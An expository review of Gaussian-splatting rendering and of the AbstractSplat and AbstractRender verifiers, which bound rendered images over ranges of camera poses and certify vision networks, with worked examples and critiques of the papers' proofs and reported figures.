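A splat scene is a list of soft, coloured blobs. Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023) introduced the technique in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* as a faster alternative to neural radiance fields. Their software starts from photographs of a static scene and a sparse cloud of 3D points, a by-product of working out where each photograph was taken. It turns the points into blobs, then repeatedly renders them and adjusts them to match the photographs more closely, adding and removing some as it goes. The finished scenes had one to five million blobs, and a graphics card could draw them in full HD at 30 or more frames per second.

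Each blob is a 3D Gaussian with four properties: a centre μ, an opacity o between 0 and 1, a colour c, and a 3 × 3 covariance matrix Σ that sets its size, shape and direction. Its density at a point x is

exp( −½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

which is 1 at the centre and fades outward. For a round blob with a standard deviation of 20 cm, Σ has 0.04 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Unequal values stretch the blob into an ellipsoid, which can be as flat as a coin or as thin as a needle.

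In Kerbl and colleagues' scenes, a blob's colour can change with the viewing direction, which lets splats reproduce shiny surfaces. AbstractSplat gives each blob one fixed colour, so it omits these effects.

### From a blob to a pixel in four steps

**Step 1** converts each Gaussian to the camera's coordinates. If T is the camera's position and R is its rotation, the centre μ becomes R(μ − T) = (x, y, z) and the covariance Σ becomes RΣRᵀ.

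**Step 2** projects it onto the image. The centre lands at m = (f·x/z + c₁, f·y/z + c₂), where (c₁, c₂) is the middle of the image. Perspective would slightly distort the blob's outline, so the renderer replaces the projection near the centre by a linear map J, whose two rows are

(f/z, 0, −f·x/z²) and (0, f/z, −f·y/z²).

The blob's footprint in the image is then a 2D Gaussian with covariance S = J(RΣRᵀ)Jᵀ. The renderer itself uses this linear approximation, so a proof about the renderer doesn't need to account for the approximation error.

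**Step 3** computes the effective opacity, the share of light that the blob blocks at pixel p:

a = o · exp( −½ (p − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (p − m) )

**Step 4** blends the colours. Each Gaussian contributes its colour times its effective opacity, reduced by every Gaussian in front of it:

pixel colour = Σᵢ cᵢ aᵢ · Π (1 − aⱼ), where the product runs over all j in front of i.

In this example, the round 20 cm blob with an opacity of 0.9 is 10 metres ahead of the camera and half a metre to the right. The focal length is 100 pixel widths, and the image centre is at column 24, row 24. The blob's centre lands in column 29, and its footprint has a standard deviation of about 2 pixels. Two columns further right, in column 31, the exponent is about −0.5, so the effective opacity is 0.9 × 0.61 ≈ 0.55. If the camera can slide 10 cm to either side, the blob's centre lands between columns 28 and 30, and the effective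 opacity at the same pixel in column 31 lies between about 0.29 and 0.79.

Depth order matters in the last step. If a red Gaussian with an effective opacity of 0.6 is in front of a green one with 0.5, the pixel has 0.6 of red and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of green. With the green one in front, it has 0.5 of green and 0.3 of red. The renderer orders Gaussians by the depth of their centres. *BOGausS*, a 2025 paper on training splats, describes this as an approximate depth order. Two overlapping Gaussians therefore swap places all at once when the order of their centres changes, and the pixel's colour jumps.

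### Carrying linear bounds through the steps

AbstractSplat runs the same four steps on sets, using CROWN for most of the computation. For example, CROWN encloses the exponential in step 3 between a chord and a tangent.

Like AIRVERIF, the March version of AbstractSplat multiplies out the division by depth. It stores z times the projected centre and z² times J, and scales the pixel's position by z² to match. These factors cancel in the exponent, so the first two steps use only additions and multiplications.

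Two operations are left that need special treatment: inverting the covariance in step 3 and sorting by depth in step 4.

### Inverting an uncertain matrix

For a 2 × 2 matrix X with entries x₁₁, x₁₂, x₂₁ and x₂₂, the textbook (adjugate) formula gives the top-left entry of the inverse as

x₂₂ / (x₁₁x₂₂ − x₁₂x₂₁).

The entry x₂₂ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as independent, and the bound becomes extremely loose if the denominator can come close to zero.

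Li, Ji and colleagues use a Taylor series instead. They pick a fixed reference matrix X₀ in the middle of the range, invert it once, and write E = −(X − X₀)X₀⁻¹ for the relative deviation. Then

X⁻¹ = X₀⁻¹ (I + E + E² + E³ + …)

provided that ‖E‖ < 1, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the series stops after the term Eᵏ, the norm of what is missing is at most

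‖X₀⁻¹‖ · ‖E‖ᵏ⁺¹ / (1 − ‖E‖).

No single entry can be larger than the norm, so subtracting this amount from every entry of the truncated series gives a lower bound, and adding it gives an upper bound. (The proof printed in the March appendix drops the minus sign in E, and Ji and colleagues restore it in the later NeurIPS paper.)

If x is an ordinary number between 0.8 and 1.2 and the reference is 1, the deviation is at most 0.2. Stopping after the first power of the deviation gives 1/x ≈ 2 − x, with an error of at most 0.2²/0.8 = 0.05. AbstractSplat stops after the eighth power by default, which would make the error in this example less than one millionth.

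If the convergence condition fails, the program splits the range of inputs and tries again. For a round Gaussian near the middle of the view, the entries of the scaled matrix grow roughly with the square of the depth z, and the condition holds only if the largest depth is less than about 2.4 times the smallest. A Gaussian 10 metres away easily meets the condition when the camera moves by a metre, but one whose depth ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 metres does not.

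The paper's numerical example gives each entry a range:

| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| x₁₁ | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| x₁₂ | −0.2 | 0.02 |
| x₂₁ | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| x₂₂ | 0.90 | 1.30 |

Li, Ji and colleagues measure looseness as the norm of the difference between the upper and lower bounds on the inverse. They report 1.22 for the adjugate method, 0.70 for the series and 0.66 for sampling. For the matrix as printed, the exact width is about 0.79, so a sound bound could not be as narrow as the 0.70 reported for the series. Changing −0.2 to −0.02 gives an exact width of 0.66, which matches the sampling figure, so the printed −0.2 is almost certainly a typo.

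For the corrected matrix, ‖E‖ is at most 0.27, and the error after eight terms is about 0.00002. The difference between 0.70 and 0.66 must therefore come mostly from bounding the polynomial over the whole range of matrices, and adding more terms would not remove it.

### Blending without a sorted list

Sorting the Gaussians by depth assigns each one to a numbered slot, with the nearest first. If the depth order is uncertain, several Gaussians could occupy the same slot, and the bounds for that slot have to cover all of them. The same bright Gaussian can then count toward the bounds for two slots at once.

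In the NeurIPS paper's appendix, Ji and colleagues work through a case with two white Gaussians. Their effective opacities are 0.8 and 0.5, and their depths are x and x + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1. The first is always in front, so the pixel's brightness is always

0.8 + (1 − 0.8) · 0.5 = 0.9.

But the separate depth ranges, [−1, 1] and [0, 2], overlap. A verifier that uses only those ranges must allow any value from 0.5 to 0.8 in both slots, and the light reaching the second slot lies between 0.2 and 0.5. The brightness then ranges from 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.6 to 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 1.2, which is brighter than white.

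AbstractSplat replaces the sorted list by a comparison of every pair. The light that reaches Gaussian i is the product, over all j, of the factors

1 − a[j] · Ind(d[i] − d[j])

where d is depth and Ind is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. A Gaussian j in front of i contributes the factor 1 − a[j], and one behind it contributes 1. In the example, the difference between the depths is exactly 1 whatever x is. Linear bounds keep track of that, so the rule gives 0.9.

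The pairwise rule suits a camera that moves without turning, because the differences between depths then stay constant. In the paper's example, which has three Gaussians and a camera whose coordinates vary by ±0.3, the upper bound on red at one pixel is 0.653 with sorting, 0.575 with the pairwise rule and 0.574 by sampling.

When the camera turns, a depth difference can change sign, and the advantage may disappear. If either of the two white Gaussians could be in front, a verifier that bounds the two indicators separately has to allow for both being 0, meaning neither Gaussian blocks the other, which gives 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. It also has to allow for both being 1, which gives 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.5. The range [0.5, 1.3] is wider than the one from sorting, although the true brightness is 0.9 in either order. Splitting the poses where the order changes would restore the exact answer, but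 a scene with thousands of overlapping splats has far too many such points.

### Gaussians at equal depth

Li, Ji and colleagues state as a lemma that the pairwise rule and sorting give the same colour for any inputs, but this is false when depths tie. Since Ind(0) is 0, two Gaussians at the same depth do not block each other, and the two white ones add up to 1.3. A sorting renderer puts one of them first and gets 0.9, whichever one it is. The error in the published proof is to treat "earlier in the sorted list" as "strictly nearer".

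The error does not affect soundness at an isolated pose where two depths cross. The bounds contain the colours from poses just before and after the crossing, and the colour at the crossing is the limit of the colours on one side or the other. But the bounds could exclude the correct colour if two overlapping Gaussians stay at equal depth throughout the range, for example because both centres lie on a wall parallel to the image plane and the camera moves without rotating.

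Exact ties of this kind should be rare in a scene that an optimiser has fitted to photographs, although rounding can turn a tiny difference into a tie. A simple fix is to count j as in front of i when their depths are equal and j comes earlier in the list. It is hard to tell whether the program already does something similar, because the NeurIPS paper's checklist describes the code as available on GitHub but the project page marks it "Coming Soon".

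### The soundness theorem

The main theorem applies to any linear set of scenes and any linear set of cameras (sets defined by linear inequalities). For every scene and camera in these sets, the colour that the four-step renderer computes for a pixel lies within AbstractSplat's bounds for that pixel.

The proof fixes one scene and one camera whose parameters lie inside the input sets, then goes through the algorithm line by line. Each addition, multiplication or exponential has linear bounds that enclose its true result, so if the inputs to a line lie inside their computed sets, the output lies inside its own. The remainder bound guarantees the same for the matrix inverse, and the lemma about pairwise blending does so for the last step. The pixel colour is the output of the final line, so it lies inside the final set.

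Given the problem with ties, the theorem needs the extra condition that overlapping Gaussians do not share a depth. It also assumes exact arithmetic.

The theorem covers the four-step formula, but practical renderers have additional steps. *A 129FPS Full HD Real-Time Accelerator for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026), a hardware paper, lists near-plane culling as the first stage of the standard pipeline, which discards Gaussians that are behind the camera or too close to it. The published algorithm for AbstractSplat has no such stage. Taken literally, it would give a Gaussian behind the camera a negative depth and draw it in front of everything else. Practical renderers also stop blending once a pixel is nearly opaque. This early stopping matters less because it changes each colour channel by at most the small share of light remaining.

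AbstractSplat must also discard Gaussians at some point. The pine-tree scene has 113,368 Gaussians, and an image of 48 × 48 pixels has 36 tiles of 8 × 8 pixels, which makes about 4.1 million Gaussian-tile pairs. Li, Ji and colleagues report processing 189,054, presumably counting each Gaussian once for every tile it can touch. Discarding a Gaussian from a tile is sound only if it cannot affect that tile from any pose in the range, and the proof does not include this step.

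### Bounds against sampled images

The test scenes are a Lego bulldozer, a road with pine trees, a model built from OpenStreetMap data, an airport from the Gazebo simulator, and a garden and a tree stump reconstructed from photographs. The airport is the largest, with 878,217 Gaussians. For each scene, the researchers chose a camera pose and a perturbation around it, computed the bounds, and rendered images from random poses in the same range for comparison.

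They measure precision by the mean pixel gap, the average distance between the upper and lower colour bounds. It is 0 for a single known image and about 1.73 if every pixel could have any colour. This table gives most of the runs:

| Scene | Perturbation | Pieces | Time | Mean gap, bounds | Mean gap, samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees | 2 m, one axis | 10 | 4 min | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Pine trees | 10 m, one axis | 100 | 48 min | 0.47 | 0.18 |
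| Pine trees | 10 m, one axis | 200 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Bulldozer | 0.1 m, all axes | 20 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Bulldozer | 0.1 rad, yaw | 10 | 22 min | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Bulldozer | 0.3 rad, yaw | 60 | 138 min | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Airport | 0.5 m, all axes | 1 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Airport | 0.001 rad, one axis | 1 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Garden | 0.05 m, one axis | 1 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
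| Stump | 0.002 m, all axes | 1 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| OpenStreetMap | 0.02 m and 0.002 rad, all axes | 1 | 2 min | 1.19 | 0.07 |

Every sampled colour fell within the bounds. Li, Ji and colleagues note that the theorem already implies this, so the result is mainly a check of the code.

It is harder to measure how loose the bounds are, because random samples understate the true gap, but some of the bounds are very loose. In the garden scene, a camera movement of 5 cm gives a mean gap of 1.10. If that gap is spread evenly over the three colour channels, the bounds allow each channel of an average pixel to vary over 64% of its full range, compared with about 5% in the samples. In the airport scene, a rotation of 0.001 radians (0.06°) gives a gap 20 times the sampled one.

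The researchers attribute most of the looseness to the repeated multiplications in the blending step. Suppose 1,000 Gaussians lie in front of a given one, and the verifier's bounds on the light each one blocks are 0% and 0.5%. If each factor is bounded separately, the share of light that gets through can range from 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, to 100%. Tiles in the pine-tree run above contain about 5,000 Gaussians on average.

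The maximum pixel gap is less informative than the mean. It is 1.73 in 10 of the 13 runs, which means the bounds allow every colour for at least one pixel. A few such pixels would matter little to a network, but the paper does not report how many there are, and none of its experiments connects the images to a controller.

### What partitions, tiles and batches cost

AbstractSplat can tighten its bounds by splitting a pose range into pieces. Only two runs in the table, both for the 10-metre movement past the pine trees, differ solely in the number of pieces. Going from 100 pieces to 200 reduced the mean gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and raised the time from 48 to 82 minutes.

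The other runs suggest that partitioning the range makes the computed bounds much tighter. The computed gap is 1.4 to 4.5 times the sampled gap in runs that divided the range, compared with 9 to 20 times in runs that used a single piece. The scenes and ranges differ, so the number of pieces may not explain the whole difference. In the runs that took little computation, the camera moves along only one axis, and each additional axis multiplies the number of pieces.

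The pairwise rule requires a lot of computation for each piece. Once a renderer has sorted N Gaussians, it needs N steps to blend a pixel, while the pairwise rule needs N². For the whole pine-tree scene, that would be almost 13 billion comparisons per pixel. AbstractSplat therefore divides the image into square tiles and uses only the Gaussians relevant to each. A tile with 5,000 Gaussians has about 25 million pairs, which AbstractSplat processes in batches to fit into the graphics card's memory.

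| Image | Tile | Batch size | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 48 | 4 × 4 | 10,000 | 283 s | 2.2 GB |
| 48 × 48 | 8 × 8 | 2,000 | 256 s | 10.0 GB |
| 48 × 48 | 8 × 8 | 10,000 | 110 s | 14.9 GB |
| 48 × 48 | 8 × 8 | 30,000 | 91 s | 21.5 GB |
| 96 × 96 | 8 × 8 | 30,000 | 256 s | 12.7 GB |

Larger tiles and batches use more memory and take less time. Once a batch is about as large as the number of Gaussians in a tile, enlarging it further saves little more time. The figures from Li, Ji and colleagues support their claim that time grows linearly with resolution, but not their claim that memory does too. The larger image needed less memory, probably because a tile of 8 × 8 pixels covers a smaller part of the view at higher resolution and contains fewer Gaussians.

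### Why thin Gaussians loosen the bounds

Some of the looseness comes from the scene itself. In the bulldozer scene, the researchers found many long, narrow Gaussians, and the bounds around them were visibly too wide even for a rotation of 0.005 radians. They print the image covariance of one such Gaussian over a range of poses, along with the bounds on its inverse:

| Entry | Covariance | Inverse |
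|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.3158 to 0.3196 | 37.9 to 51.9 |
| Off the diagonal | 0.3203 to 0.3226 | −47.8 to −34.7 |
| Bottom right | 0.3500 to 0.3508 | 34.6 to 46.9 |

No entry of the covariance varies by more than about 1.2%, but the top-left entry of the inverse varies by 37%. Computing the inverse involves dividing by the determinant, which here is the difference between two nearly equal products, about 0.111 and 0.103. A 1% change in either product changes the determinant by more than 10%. This happens even though the Gaussian is not extreme, at about seven times as long as it is wide.

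A better way to invert the matrix would not help much. If the entries of the covariance vary independently within the printed bounds, the top-left entry of the inverse really can lie anywhere between about 37 and 54. (The paper's range is slightly narrower, presumably because its linear bounds keep some of the relation between the entries.)

The effect on opacity can be large. The exponent in step 3 contains the squared distance (p − m)ᵀS⁻¹(p − m). For a pixel one column and one row away from the centre, along the Gaussian's length, this distance is the sum of the four entries of the inverse. It is about 3 when the covariance is in the middle of its range, but adding the four entries as separate intervals gives a range of −23 to 29. A squared distance cannot be negative, and a value of −23 would correspond to an opacity far above 1. AbstractSplat's linear bounds may be tighter than these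 plain intervals, but Li, Ji and colleagues report overestimated opacities from this cause.

Their remedy was to retrain the scene with a penalty on thin Gaussians. The improvement is obvious in their pictures of the resulting bounds, but they report no measurements of the bounds or of how well the retrained scene matches the original images. The match is important because Kerbl and colleagues count highly stretched splats among the strengths of their method, since a few can represent a fine structure that would otherwise take many round ones. Tighter bounds may therefore require losing some detail or using more Gaussians in scenes with wires, railings or grass.

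### Comparison with interval images of meshes

Li, Ji and colleagues compared AbstractSplat with the method Habeeb and colleagues use in CAMVERIF to compute interval images. They used two CAMVERIF scenes, the pine trees and an OpenStreetMap model, each from two viewpoints and at CAMVERIF's image size of 49 × 49 pixels. AbstractSplat cannot take a mesh as input, so they first trained splats on images rendered from the scenes' meshes.

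| View | Perturbation, all axes | Time, splats | Time, mesh | Mean gap, splats | Mean gap, mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees 1 | 0.01 m | 125 s | 222 s | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Pine trees 1 | 0.02 m | 124 s | 251 s | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Pine trees 2 | 0.01 m | 84 s | 110 s | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Pine trees 2 | 0.02 m | 88 s | 120 s | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| OpenStreetMap 1 | 0.01 m | 105 s | 26 min | 0.11 | 0.11 |
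| OpenStreetMap 1 | 0.03 m | 111 s | 29 min | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| OpenStreetMap 2 | 0.01 m | 108 s | 26 min | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| OpenStreetMap 2 | 0.03 m | 104 s | 29 min | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The abstract gives the speedup as 2 to 14 times, but individual runs range from 1.3 to almost 17 times. Part of the speedup may come from hardware, since AbstractSplat runs on a graphics card, while Habeeb and colleagues ran their own experiments on a desktop processor.

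The abstract is also too generous in describing the speedup as coming without a loss of precision. AbstractSplat's mean gap is never smaller than the mesh method's, and it grows much faster as the perturbation increases. At the first pine-tree view, doubling the perturbation more than triples AbstractSplat's mean gap, while the mesh method's stays at 0.05. AbstractSplat has the smaller maximum gap in seven of the eight runs, but the maximum describes only one pixel.

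Li, Ji and colleagues argue that the faster tool can make up for this by splitting the range into smaller pieces. By their own figures, the splitting would take more time than the tool saves. An AbstractSplat run takes about as long for a small range as for a large one, and because the ranges are three-dimensional, halving the size of the pieces means eight times as many runs. Cutting the 0.02-metre range at the first pine-tree view into 0.01-metre pieces therefore takes eight runs, or about 17 minutes, compared with four minutes for the mesh method. For the first OpenStreetMap view, the 0.03-metre range takes 27 runs, or about 47 minutes, compared with 29 minutes for the mesh method, though the bounds might then be slightly tighter.

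The two methods also bound images of different scenes. The researchers describe the converted scenes as visually indistinguishable from the meshes, but a splat's soft edge and a triangle's sharp one give different colours at some pixels. AbstractSplat's bounds hold only for the splat scene, and some of the difference in the gaps may come from the scenes rather than the algorithms.

AbstractSplat's clearest advantage is that it can handle rotation, which the mesh method cannot. Its bounds under rotation vary a good deal. At the second pine-tree view, a rotation of 0.01 radians gives a mean gap of 0.08 in 35 seconds. At both OpenStreetMap views, a rotation of only 0.001 radians gives a mean gap of 0.51. For a drone that sways by one degree, or about 0.017 radians, the rotation range would need to be split into many pieces for each image.

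### Ranges of scenes

The theorem allows the scene to vary as well as the camera, so a single abstract image can cover a tree that might stand in several places. Li, Ji and colleagues fixed the camera in the pine-tree scene and varied the Gaussians that make up two trees. In separate runs, they changed the red channel by up to 0.5, moved the trees by up to a metre, and made the trees mostly transparent with an uncertain opacity. The bounds contained the sampled images in every run but were somewhat looser for opacity.

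In the NeurIPS paper, Ji and colleagues report the mean gap for two of these cases. When the positions of the Gaussians vary by 0.1, the mean gap is 0.27, compared with 0.11 by sampling. When they vary by 0.2, it is 0.41, compared with 0.25. When opacity varies by 0.1, the mean gap is 0.29, compared with 0.14 by sampling, and when it varies by 0.2, the gap is 0.59, compared with 0.27. These runs kept the camera still, so they leave out uncertainty about the camera, which would add to uncertainty about the scene.

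## Certifying networks on splat and neural radiance field scenes

AbstractSplat computes bounds on images, but its experiments do not pass them to a network. Ji and colleagues presented its successor, AbstractRender, at NeurIPS in December 2025. AbstractRender passes the interval images to networks that classify an object, detect it or estimate the camera's position. It also handles neural radiance fields (NeRFs). For splats, it keeps AbstractSplat's bounds on the matrix inverse and on depth order.

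### Rendering a radiance field along a ray

A NeRF stores a scene in neural networks instead of a list of objects. One network takes a point in space and returns its density, which is how strongly the scene blocks light there. Another takes the point and a viewing direction and returns a colour, so a shiny surface can look different from different sides. To colour one pixel, the renderer follows these steps:

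1. It draws a ray from the camera's position T through the pixel, in a direction r of length 1.
2. It divides the ray into N equal segments, out to a maximum distance L, and takes the middle of each as a sample point: xᵢ = T + r·(2i − 1)L/(2N).
3. It runs the networks to get the density oᵢ and colour cᵢ at each point, and converts the density to an effective opacity: aᵢ = 1 − exp(−oᵢL/N).
4. It blends the colours by the same formula as a splat renderer, with sample points in place of Gaussians.

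With L = 6 metres and N = 3, the sample points are 1, 3 and 5 metres from the camera, and each represents 2 metres of the ray. A segment with a density of 0.35 per metre has an effective opacity of 1 − exp(−0.7), or about 0.50, so it blocks about half the light.

If the camera pose is a range, the position of each sample point is also a range. CROWN propagates linear bounds through the ray formula, the two scene networks and the exponential. A rotation of 0.01 radians moves a sample point by 1 cm at 1 metre from the camera and by 50 cm at 50 metres, so the position ranges are wider far from the camera.

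Every step is a continuous function, so dividing the pose range into small enough pieces makes the bounds as tight as desired. This guarantee applies to a renderer with evenly spaced samples. NeRF software usually adds a second round of samples where the first round detected something solid, but the published algorithm omits this second round.

### Blending from back to front

The blending formula uses each opacity many times. Raising the first sample's opacity, a₁, adds more of its colour and also dims every sample behind it. A verifier that bounds each sample's contribution separately ignores this dependence. Its upper bound can treat the first sample as fairly opaque when adding its colour, but as fairly transparent when adding the colours behind it.

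AbstractRender avoids this by starting from the farthest sample. It sets the pixel's colour p to black and updates it at each sample, moving toward the camera:

p ← aᵢcᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)p

For known inputs, this recursion gives the same colour as the original sum. But each update is a weighted average of the sample's colour and the colour of everything behind it, and each opacity appears in only one update.

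Ji and colleagues illustrate the gain with five samples and a single colour channel. The colours are known, and each opacity is uncertain by ±0.1. The bounds build up like this:

| Sample | Colour | Opacity | Range of p after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (farthest) | 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.56 to 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.73 to 0.849 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.838 to 0.940 |
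| 1 (nearest) | 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.826 to 0.926 |

At sample 4, the lowest opacity and a black background give the lowest value, 0.7 · 0.8 + 0.3 · 0 = 0.56. The highest opacity and the brightest background give the highest value, 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.73. Sample 1 has a darker colour than anything behind it, so there the highest opacity gives the lowest value and the lowest opacity gives the highest.

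Linear bounds on the original sum give [0.780, 1.029], which is 2.5 times as wide and includes values brighter than white. Plain interval arithmetic on the same sum would give [0.533, 1.323].

The researchers also tried 10,000 random sets of opacities, which gave values between 0.831 and 0.922. The recursion's range of [0.826, 0.926] is exact, apart from rounding, because the opacities in the example vary independently and a brighter background never makes the result darker, so the extremes of one update lead to the extremes of the next. In a real scene, all the colours and opacities depend on the same camera pose, so the bounds are again somewhat loose. The recursion also takes longer to compute, because the bounds pass through the samples one after another.

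### Why the recursion needs a fixed depth order

The recursion can start only if the order of the samples is known. The order is always known on a NeRF ray, because the renderer always places sample 1 nearest the camera. Gaussians have fixed positions in the scene, so their order can change when the camera rotates, but not when it translates without rotating.

If a red Gaussian is 1 cm nearer than a green one and 20 cm to one side of it, turning the camera by about 3° in the right direction reverses their depth order, and the pixel's colour jumps. A recursion that assumed red was always in front could miss the colour after the jump, so its bounds would be unsound. AbstractRender therefore has to compare the splats' depths pairwise when the camera turns, which gives looser bounds.

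### Bounds for nine ranges of camera poses

Ji and colleagues built each test scene twice, once with splats and once as a NeRF, and ran AbstractRender on an A100 graphics card. For comparison, they divided each pose range into hundreds or thousands of pieces, rendered 50 images in each, and recorded the lowest and highest value of every colour channel. The gaps in this table are mean pixel gaps:

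| Scene | Camera range | Time, splats | Time, NeRF | Gap, splats | Gap, NeRF | Gap, samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldozer | 0.1 rad, yaw | 22 min | 25 min | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Chair | 0.1 rad, yaw | 17 min | 20 min | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Drums | 0.1 m | 5.3 min | 5.8 min | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Pine trees | 2 m | 4.1 min | 4.9 min | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Pine trees | 10 m | 24 min | 28 min | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
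| Airport | 0.027 rad, roll | 27 min | 35 min | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Airport | 0.03 rad, roll | 30 min | 43 min | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Garden | 0.5 m | 20 min | 11 min | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Airplane | 2 m | 16 min | 19 min | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The NeRF bounds are tighter in every row. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the recursion, which they say splats cannot use because rotation changes the depth order. This explains only the four rows in which the camera turns. In the other five, the camera moves in a straight line, so the order of the Gaussians is fixed too, yet the splat bounds are still looser. Ji and colleagues may not have applied the recursion to splats in those rows. The NeRF scenes may also be blurrier, so that their pixels change less as the camera moves. The table is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because it gives only one sampled gap for each range,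 although the two kinds of scene produce different images.

Ji and colleagues report an over-approximation error of "up to 3%" compared with sampling in their abstract and "no more than 3%" on their project page, but they don't define the error in either place. One reasonable measure is the difference between the computed and sampled mean gaps, as a share of the largest possible gap of 1.73. By this measure, three of the 18 results (the NeRF chair, drums and garden) are within 3%, and the other 15 range from 3.5% to 21%. If the difference is instead taken as a share of the sampled gap, only the NeRF chair is within 3%, and the splat bounds for the 2-metre pine-tree range are 4.5 times as wide as the sampled ones.

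So the 3% figure holds in the best cases but is not an upper limit. Sampling misses some of the real variation, so the true errors are smaller than these, but the claim uses sampling as its baseline. The abstract also mentions scenes with up to a million Gaussians, while the largest scene listed in the paper, the airport, has 617,371.

The maximum pixel gap is 1.73 for the bulldozer, the chair and both pine-tree ranges, with both splats and NeRFs, so in each of these runs the bounds give a network verifier no information about at least one pixel. For the chair, this gap reflects real variation between images. The largest sampled gap is 1.72, so at least one pixel covers almost the whole colour range, as can happen when the edge of an object passes over it. For the pine trees, the largest sampled gap is only 1.37.

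### Classifying an object from a full circle of viewpoints

The first certification experiment uses a ResNet pretrained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The camera circles an airplane, a car or a truck at a fixed distance and height. Ji and colleagues divide the circle into equal partitions, compute an interval image for each, and use CROWN to bound the network's class scores over that interval image. They certify a partition if the lower bound on the correct class's score is higher than the upper bound on every other class's score.

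| Object | Scene model | Partitions | Correct by sampling | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | splats | 62,832 | 96.0% | 74.5% | 1,140.5 min |
| Car | splats | 62,832 | 96.3% | 76.7% | 879.6 min |
| Truck | splats | 62,832 | 71.8% | 31.9% | 963.4 min |
| Airplane | NeRF | 3,142 | 25.6% | 22.8% | 94.3 min |
| Car | NeRF | 3,142 | 75.9% | 42.1% | 118.6 min |

A full circle is about 6.2832 radians, so each splat partition covers 0.0001 radians, or 0.006°. The airplane run took 19 hours, which is about 1.1 seconds per partition. At a distance of 40 metres, the camera moves about 4 mm within each partition.

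The NeRF partitions are 20 times as wide as the splat partitions and took about two seconds each, so the whole circle took less than two hours. The camera rotates as it orbits an object, which rules out the recursion for splats and may be why splats needed much smaller partitions.

For the splat airplane, the true share of partitions where the network is always correct lies between 74.5% and 96.0%. The lower figure counts only certified partitions, and the upper figure counts every partition where sampling found no mistake. About 13,500 partitions had no sampled mistake but were not certified.

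Geng and colleagues give two reasons why a piece of a range can remain undecided. A "mixed" piece contains both good and bad outcomes, so no bound can certify it as a whole. A "loose" piece has only one kind of outcome, but the bounds are too wide to prove it. On a circle cut this finely, a mixed piece occurs only where the classifier's answer changes, so almost all of the 13,500 undecided pieces must be loose unless the answer changes thousands of times around the circle.

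The looseness could come from the image bounds, from treating pixels as independent, or from CROWN's bounds on the ResNet, and the published results do not show which. Splitting undecided cases further with α,β-CROWN would reduce only the looseness from CROWN's bounds.

The two scenes used different camera positions and partition sizes, so the table is not a direct comparison of splats and NeRFs. In the splat scene, the camera was 40 metres from the airplane and 10 metres higher, so it looked down at about 14°. In the NeRF scene, it was the same distance away but 36 metres higher, so it looked down at about 64°. Airplanes look unusual from that angle, which may explain why the classifier was right in only a quarter of the NeRF partitions.

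Certification was most successful when the camera saw a distinctive part of the object, such as the side of the airplane or the car. Ji and colleagues describe their guarantees as the first for standard vision networks over a full 360° sweep. They credit camera-motion smoothing, a 2022 method that randomly samples camera movements, with the first certificates for small movements in all six pose dimensions.

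The sweep varies only the camera's angle around the object, so the certified poses all lie on a circle. The proof does not cover a camera even one millimetre above that circle.

### Estimating position and detecting objects

The other two experiments move the camera along a straight line. For pose estimation, Ji and colleagues took GateNet, a network designed to help racing drones find gates, and retrained it on pictures of their airplane and truck. A partition is certified if the estimated position is provably within 20% of the true one for every image. For object detection, they used a YOLO2-type detector with a backbone from the 2023 verification competition, and a partition is certified if the detector provably reports a box with confidence above a set threshold.

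| Task | Object | Scene model | Camera range | Correct by sampling | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | Airplane | splats | 6 m | 52.4% | 23.3% | 362 min |
| Pose | Truck | splats | 1 m | 37.6% | 22.2% | 311 min |
| Pose | Airplane | NeRF | 20 m | 46.7% | 37.2% | 82 min |
| Pose | Truck | NeRF | 2 m | 75.1% | 70.0% | 53 min |
| Detection | Airplane | splats | 6 m | 81.5% | 51.4% | 422 min |
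| Detection | Truck | splats | 1 m | 47.2% | 42.4% | 367 min |
| Detection | Airplane | NeRF | 3.5 m | 92.2% | 80.4% | 121 min |
| Detection | Truck | NeRF | 1.5 m | 100.0% | 71.0% | 67 min |

The certified shares are low partly because the networks make errors. Along the splat truck's range, for example, sampling showed that the pose estimator met the tolerance in only 37.6% of partitions, and no verifier could certify more than that. For detection on the NeRF truck, by contrast, sampling found no failures, but 29% of partitions remain uncertified.

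Both success criteria leave questions open. If the 20% tolerance means 20% of the distance to the object, an estimator that always gave the same answer could pass in every partition, because the splat airplane is 174 metres away and the camera moves by only 6 metres. The real estimator failed in almost half of the partitions, which suggests either that Ji and colleagues measured the error differently or that the estimator was very poor.

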